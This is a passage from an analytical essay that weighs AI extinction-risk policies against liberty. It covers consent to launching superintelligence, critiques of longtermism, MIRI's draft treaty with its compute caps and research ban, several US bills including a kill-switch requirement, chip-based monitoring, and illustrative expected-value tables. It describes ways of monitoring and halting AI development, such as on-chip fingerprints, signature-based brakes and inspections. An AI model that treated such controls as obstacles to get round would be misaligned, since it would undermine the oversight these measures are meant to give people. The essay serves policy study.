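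All these people would share the risk of a single launch, so someone has to decide for them. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Häggström is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and suggests developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Russell made a similar objection to nuclear war on behalf of people in neutral countries.

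A halt imposes a risk without consent too, because some people will die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die of a disease, which would make the launch harder to justify than the halt. A government can also hold another vote on a halt the next year, while nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone. That is a good reason to ask for more agreement before a launch than before a short halt. This reason weakens as the halt gets longer, because the people who die in the meantime don't get to vote again.

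Häggström's majority would probably choose to wait. Half the world's people are in their early thirties or younger, and Bostrom's formula gives them a reason to wait unless the risk is already low. Bostrom warns that if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait another few decades, and the launch may never happen. He thinks competition would usually prevent that, but an international body with sole control over the date might postpone it forever.

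On LessWrong, Bostrom replied to the complaint about consent by separating what would be good for people from who should choose. A doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. Bostrom also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. That forecast may be realistic, but it is not a good reason to leave legitimacy out of the advice.

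### How much priority the public gives to extinction

In *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), the psychologists Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report five studies of how important people think it is to prevent human extinction, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. A 2023 draft by Coleman and Caviola reported the same two figures from six studies of 2,541 people.

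The participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets, but they saw it as one important issue among several. This view is close to giving survival a large finite weight and far from giving it lexical priority. Even the 30% is a weaker standard than threshold priority, because people can rank an issue first and still refuse to sacrifice everything else for it.

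Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds with arguments, but had little success. Supporters of a strict survival rule might answer that the public is wrong, as it has been about many moral questions. But a democratic government would still struggle to maintain a harsh policy that most voters thought out of proportion to the danger.

The studies covered extinction from any cause, so a government can't learn from them what people would give up to reduce the risk from AI. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* discusses a survey in which Americans' fears also included asteroids, infertility, alien invasion and acts of God, so two people who both answer 5% may want completely different policies.

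A median can also hide a large minority with much stronger beliefs. One-third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive…* The psychologist Matthew Billet, who led that research, says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that such beliefs significantly affect how people respond to global threats. But the end of the world can mean a religious event that believers think people can't and shouldn't prevent, so expecting it doesn't necessarily mean supporting a safety policy.

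### The charge that a small group sets the priority

If ordinary people see extinction as one problem among several, it matters who persuaded governments to treat it as more than that. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risks themselves, argued that their field's most influential approach rests on a moral outlook few people share. This outlook combines a utilitarian concern for total wellbeing, longtermism, and the hope that technology will transform humanity. Someone who holds it may consider a failure to settle space a catastrophe comparable to extinction, which most people would not.

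Cremer and Kemp also feared that the approach encourages dangerous remedies, including mass surveillance, and that governments could misuse talk of extinction to claim exceptional powers. They wanted researchers to study separately how extinction might happen and why it would be bad, to bring in people with other values and training, and to make policy recommendations more democratic. Separating the two questions seems sensible, since people who reject longtermism still need to know whether an AI system could kill everyone. But the separation can't be complete, because somebody has to decide which outcomes are bad enough to study.

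In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary argued that the effective altruism movement, from which much of longtermism grew, looks for benefits it can measure and neglects the political and economic institutions that cause suffering. She extended the criticism to longtermism in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023). She argued that talk of humanity's vast future draws attention away from present injustice and the people who resist it, and suits wealthy donors who gain from existing institutions.

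Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks longtermism is dangerous as well as distracting. In *Against Longtermism* (2021), Torres argued that almost any harm to people alive today could seem justified to protect a future that could contain astronomical numbers of people. As an example, Torres cited Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries have more influence on the long-term future.

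Longtermists reply that they don't accept these conclusions as guides to action. Toby Ord warned readers of *The Precipice* (2020) against fanaticism and against taking irreversible steps alone, and MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should not violate others' rights for the sake of the long term. These limits are sincere, but they come from other moral principles rather than from the arithmetic of 10¹⁶ future lives, so anyone who relies on them has accepted that survival doesn't override everything else.

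A better reply is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't need longtermism. An AI that killed everyone would kill the poor and the oppressed too, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports much more spending on safety for the sake of people who are mostly already alive. This answers the charge that only believers in a vast future could care about extinction, but not Crary's complaint about money and attention, since a philanthropist who pays for AI safety research may spend less on fighting poverty. Neither side has established how much less.

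Putting present people first doesn't settle AI policy. Bostrom does so in his models, and he cites the needs of the sick and the poor as a reason to build superintelligence sooner. Crary and Torres would presumably object that the same few companies would still decide how much risk to take and control any resulting cures. Cremer and Kemp's demand for wider participation applies at least as much to rushing superintelligence as to halting it. But a vote among people alive today would exclude everyone born later, who, as Jonas complained, have no power over the governments that decide whether they will exist.

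## Judging current AI proposals that trade liberty for safety

Most people alive today won't get to vote on the AI plans that governments are considering, and later generations can't, but both can still judge them. When a proposal trades liberty for safety, five questions cover most of what matters: how much extinction risk it would remove, which liberties it would limit, whether people could reverse it, who would control it, and whether a milder measure would work as well.

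### A worldwide ban on superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so no country should be free to build one. They suggest nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the book's website, describes itself as illustrative and says its writers are not policymakers.

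The draft's main limits count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
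| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Keeping chips together with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Banned, or permitted under monitoring |

The treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of mid-2025. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it when it was written, but they warn that better algorithms could undermine it. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after four years of research a developer could match a 10²⁴-operation model with about 1.2 ×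 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in nine days, compared with two years for 10²⁴. A limit on chips alone would therefore soon have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose banning research into better algorithms instead.

The research ban is the treaty's most serious restriction on liberty. It would cover doing, teaching, publishing and funding prohibited work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. It is unclear whether the US Constitution would allow such a ban. The US government already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the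 moment anyone thinks of it, and in 1979 it dropped the case that might have tested whether this rule violates the First Amendment.

Most other people would notice much less, because they could keep using existing AI systems and the draft has exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. This is far less intrusive than Bostrom's Panopticon, where everyone wears a camera.

The ban has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems of AI alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend) and governments have strong controls on misuse. But the treaty's Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, could act only by consensus, so either government could keep the ban in place even if the other, and most of the world, wanted to relax it. The same rule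 partly protects each government from the other, since neither could tighten the limits alone for long. The head of the technical body could tighten them in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their proposed treaty would encourage authoritarian rule by arguing that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This is a good argument if the alternative to the treaty is a company or government with a superintelligence that obeys it. But the treaty would only postpone that problem, because one of the suggested conditions for lifting the ban is a single, globally monitored AI project, which somebody would also have to control.

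A milder version of the treaty might use chips whose activity can be verified without moving them or admitting foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect good versions of these chips to take two to five years to develop. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be long enough.

Delay could also make a harsher treaty necessary. The draft focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much themselves. Once models can, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use existing models. Members of Congress are already drafting limits on automated AI research, so a treaty signed now might have to be more intrusive than the draft.

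### Yudkowsky's claim about nuclear war

Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide halt two years earlier, in the Time essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023). He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and to declare that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He later explained that he meant countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs, not that anyone should use nuclear weapons first.

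The claim is easy to defend as a comparison of outcomes, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, as in Parfit's example. Comparing risks is harder. Suppose an air strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion people. That is 500 million expected deaths, so if only the eight billion people alive today count, the strike has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 6.25 percentage points. If future generations count too, and a nuclear war has a 2% chance of ending civilisation for good, lowering the chance of extinction by slightly more than 0.2 points is enough.

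Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so for him the strike could pass either test. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 2% should reject it on the first test. They should accept it on the second test only if one strike would remove more than a tenth of that risk. A single strike probably wouldn't remove that much, because the country could rebuild its data centre in a bunker.

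The draft treaty is more cautious. Scher and colleagues call a superintelligence built outside the treaty "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange", which ranks the two dangers equally. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. A government that announced Yudkowsky's ranking might deter some countries from building large data centres, but it would have to carry out its threat if one of them built one anyway, and nobody could reverse the result.

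### One project to build superintelligence

Other proposals would let a single project build superintelligence and stop everyone else from doing so. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international project whose member states would ban all other advanced AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A 2025 Senate bill would require officials to prepare options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. The same bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists civil liberties among the things advanced AI puts at risk.

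The case for a single project is that it removes the pressure to rush. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing extinction. Their combined risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, while one project as careful as any of them would carry a 2% risk. The tyranny calculation in the discussion of surveillance implies that the project would be worth creating if its chance of becoming a worthless permanent tyranny were below 7.8%.

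But the companies use similar methods, so their risks are probably not independent. If one company's methods produce a dangerous system, the others' probably will too. If the combined risk were 3%, the highest acceptable chance of tyranny would fall to about 1%, and a project with sole control of the world's most capable AI could hardly meet that standard. A national project also can't stop foreign rivals and might frighten them into hurrying.

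A government could close or break up a single AI project before it succeeded, but afterwards the people in charge might be able to refuse. A milder measure would be to keep several projects under common safety rules, with outside inspectors who could stop any of them. Developers would still be under some pressure to rush, but a coup would need the cooperation of many more people.

### The bills before Congress

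*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on the most advanced AI that were before Congress or in draft at the start of December 2026. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows how they differ.

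| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer must do | Limits on the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it | The regulator could cap the growth of capabilities and require human oversight of AI research |

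The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most to reduce the risk of extinction, because it is the only bill that deals with AI systems improving AI. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and no American law can stop a foreign developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Nobody has published an estimate of how much any of the bills would lower the risk.

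The sponsors of these proposals don't rely on extinction alone. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) mentions the existential threat to humankind but also national security, the economy and the failure to regulate social media. The July version of Rep. Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which she has since revised, set a threshold far below extinction. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" included a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines for dangers of that size, so someone who gives extinction no special priority could support the bill. For the same reason, its supporters can't justify every use of its powers by appealing to the special badness of extinction.

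The bills mainly limit the freedom of companies that build the most advanced models, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a ban on research, and Congress could repeal any of them. The main danger is political control. A Commerce Secretary who can block a model could use that power against a company that had annoyed the president, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this worry is realistic. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises due process under the SAFE AI Act and describes an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power resembles Walzer's supreme emergency, but it has a lower standard and permits a much less drastic act.

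In September, a coalition of safety groups sent the Senate a letter demanding, at minimum, binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. The letter was published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a discussion draft Anthropic circulated in October is weaker still, and that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

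Two narrower bills would restrict liberty very little. One would direct a government centre to track how well AI systems can do AI research (Office of Rep. Whitesides). The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down (Office of Rep. Lieu). Neither would stop a company from building something dangerous, but the tracking would give the government better evidence before it tried harsher measures.

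### Defences, resilience and narrower checks

Some writers would rather make the world harder to harm than restrict AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Few people would lose any liberty, and no central authority would control the result. If a third of the extinction risk from AI came from engineered diseases, defences that stopped half of that third would remove a sixth of the total risk.

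Scher and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Attack may be much cheaper than defence for some weapons, and even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have a head start. They are right that air filters would not stop a superintelligence with many other ways to kill people. We therefore should not rely on defences alone, but this limitation does not justify going without them.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people will be able to keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They recommend resilience, or preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening cyber-defences. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers because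 this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

If advocates of resilience are right about AI, resilience is clearly better than a ban. If they are wrong, it could fail completely, because nobody recovers from extinction. Their approach is also less reversible than it looks, because nobody can get back every copy of a model once a developer has published it for anyone to download, whereas a government can lift a restriction. The best response to this uncertainty may be to adopt the resilience measures, which are useful either way, and to judge the release of each powerful model separately.

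A third approach is to keep the restrictions but make the monitoring reveal less. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would see all the code and data for every training run above 10²² operations, including trade secrets and personal information. Other checks in the same draft are much less revealing. Training currently needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit the speed of the cables in a data centre without reading anyone's messages. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed chips that occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model held in their memory. Inspectors could check a sample of chips against the developer's account of its training without taking the model away.

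Buterin combined a similar idea with an emergency brake in a 2025 essay. Large AI chips would need new signatures each week from three international bodies, and the signatures would work for every chip or for none. In a crisis, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, but they could not single out a company or country, and they would not learn what anyone was computing. But chips already in use lack this mechanism, and a state with skilled engineers might disable it in new ones. These methods would still limit who can build AI, but they could enforce that limit without watching people.

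### Accepting more risk so that democracies lead

Many people also favor the opposite trade, accepting a higher risk of extinction to prevent an authoritarian government from getting superintelligence first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead by building AI quickly and denying rivals advanced chips. President Trump has similarly argued that a slowdown would help China. Like Hook, people who argue this way think some futures are bad enough to justify taking risks to avoid them.

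The calculation has the same form as before. Assume that racing carries a 10% risk of extinction and gives democracies an 80% chance of leading, while slowing down alone carries a 5% risk but leaves them only a 50% chance. Assume also that a future under authoritarian leadership is worth half as much as one under democratic leadership. The expected values are

racing: 0.90 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81,

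slowing down alone: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71.

Racing is better on these assumptions, and stays better until its extinction risk exceeds about 21%. But if authoritarian leadership is worth 0.9, perhaps because such regimes eventually reform, slowing down is slightly better, at 0.90 to racing's 0.88. People who favour a race therefore have to believe that the rival's victory would be very bad and lasting.

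They also have to compare the race with an agreement, not just with slowing down unilaterally. Suppose a verified halt on both sides carries the same 5% risk, and authoritarian leadership is again worth half as much. The halt then beats the race if democracies would still have at least a 71% chance of leading when it ended. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up America's technological lead. The size of that loss depends on what each side may do during the halt.

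The other questions also raise problems for supporters of a race. Extinction is as irreversible as any tyranny. A race would put the most powerful AI under the control of a few companies or one country's executive, who might use it against citizens at home, and a democratic lead would then be worth less than 1. There are also milder ways to stay ahead, such as preventing the theft of models and enforcing export controls on chips, which slow the rival down without requiring anyone to skip safety tests. A coalition with a longer lead could also give up some of it to proceed more cautiously.

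### The draft treaty at 2% and 50%

The table uses two estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction if governments do nothing new, 2% and 50%, so people who disagree about that risk can check whether the disagreement changes their verdict on the treaty. A free future is worth 1, and extinction and permanent tyranny are both worth 0. Every input is invented for illustration, including the share of AI risk that each option removes and its chance of leading to permanent tyranny. The last option goes beyond anything Scher and colleagues propose.

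| Option | Share of AI risk removed | Chance of permanent tyranny | Expected value at 2% | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.500 |
| Licensing and inspections of big developers | 20% | 0.3% | 0.981 | 0.598 |
| Draft treaty | 50% | 3% | 0.960 | 0.728 |
| Treaty plus monitoring of all home computers | 60% | 20% | 0.794 | 0.640 |

For the treaty at 2%, for example, the chance of survival rises to 99%, and 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.960.

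The treaty's ranking depends heavily on the level of risk. At 2% it is worse than doing nothing, because there is too little risk to remove, and at 50% it is the best option by a wide margin. On these assumptions, it becomes better than licensing when the risk reaches about 8.6%. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so whether the treaty ranks above licensing could depend on which average is used.

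Licensing beats doing nothing at both risk estimates, though only barely at 2%, and adding home-computer monitoring to the treaty makes it worse at both. Someone who is unsure about the risk can therefore support licensing, oppose home monitoring, and keep looking for evidence about the treaty. A government that put survival before every other goal would choose the monitoring at either estimate, because it gives the highest chance of survival.

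Assuming that doing nothing carries no risk of tyranny is generous to that option. Suppose there is a 5% chance that whoever first controls a superintelligence sets up a permanent tyranny, that licensing would not change this, and that the treaty's 3% already covers whoever builds superintelligence after the ban ends. With a 2% chance of extinction if nothing is done, doing nothing is then worth 0.931, licensing 0.932 and the treaty 0.960, so the treaty is the best option even for someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely. This is a numerical version of Scher and colleagues' reply about authoritarianism. It works only if a long ban would lead to better control of superintelligence, which nobody can promise.

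The answer changes if we count only people alive today. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching a superintelligence now at a 50% risk of extinction gives the average person 700 more years of life. A twenty-year ban that halved the risk would give about 650, because many people would die waiting. A ten-year ban with the same effect would give about 830. At a 2% risk, launching immediately is better than either ban. Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for life extension and ignores future generations should therefore accept a ban only if the risk is high and the ban is fairly short.

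Better protection against abuse could matter as much as better forecasts. If safeguards cut the treaty's chance of tyranny from 3% to 1%, and the other original assumptions stayed the same, the treaty would be better than licensing once the risk of extinction passed about 2.3%, instead of 8.6%. People who want strong measures against extinction therefore have their own reason to insist on limits to them.

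### Safeguards and signs that a measure is outgrowing its purpose

An expiry date makes officials justify keeping a power, so its opponents don't have to find the votes to repeal it. American lawmakers included one in an earlier draft AI bill, though to protect the states rather than the companies. The bill would have overridden state AI laws for only three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft works the same way, but the ban as a whole has no expiry date. MIRI has a reason for this, since a ban that lapsed during a political quarrel could start a sudden race. One compromise would be to keep the ban on the largest training runs until governments lift it, but let the powers to question researchers and restrict publications expire every two years unless governments vote to renew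 them.

Expiry dates are a weak safeguard if renewal becomes routine. After the September 2001 attacks, Section 215 of the Patriot Act gave investigators wider access to business records until a set expiry date. Congress renewed the provision several times, and the government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only through a 2013 leak. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. The provision lapsed the next month, and a day later Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. The deadline and the court helped to end the programme, but only after the public knew about it.

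A narrow scope needs someone to check that officials keep to it. Legislators can define the scope by equipment, such as data centres above a certain size, which is harder to stretch than a phrase like "dangerous research". They can also forbid officials to use inspection data for tax, immigration or ordinary criminal cases. Companies should be able to appeal to a court against an order to withdraw a model, and the court should be able to hear the appeal quickly and in secret if necessary. The order could stay in force during the appeal if the danger is immediate. Researchers should also be able to appeal to a court against a ban on publishing.

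Shared control means that no single office can both find a violation and punish it. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, independent organisations would do the testing and the government would decide how to act on the results. That protects companies from a hostile minister, provided the testers don't depend on the companies for income. In July, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, included a yearly report to Congress on whether the testers were independent of the AI industry. Sharing control between countries is harder, because two governments that distrust each other over chips may still cooperate against their own dissidents.

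Some signs that restrictions are expanding appear early. Until 1996 the United States used its arms export rules to restrict cryptography, which Scher and colleagues list as a precedent for their research ban. Rules meant for weapons held back software that ordinary people needed to protect their messages and bank accounts. With AI, a similar sign would be a growing list of banned research topics that have little to do with general-purpose systems. It would also be worrying if officials kept lowering the limit on chips without publishing evidence that smaller machines had become dangerous, or if they renewed emergency orders after the model had passed its tests.

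Exemptions deserve as much attention as restrictions. The draft treaty would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence sites, though the sites' owners would still have to prove that they were not building superintelligence. If inspections of universities and small companies became stricter while inspections of military data centres became rarer, the treaty would protect the governments' own AI projects from competition, and the risk of extinction from those projects would remain.
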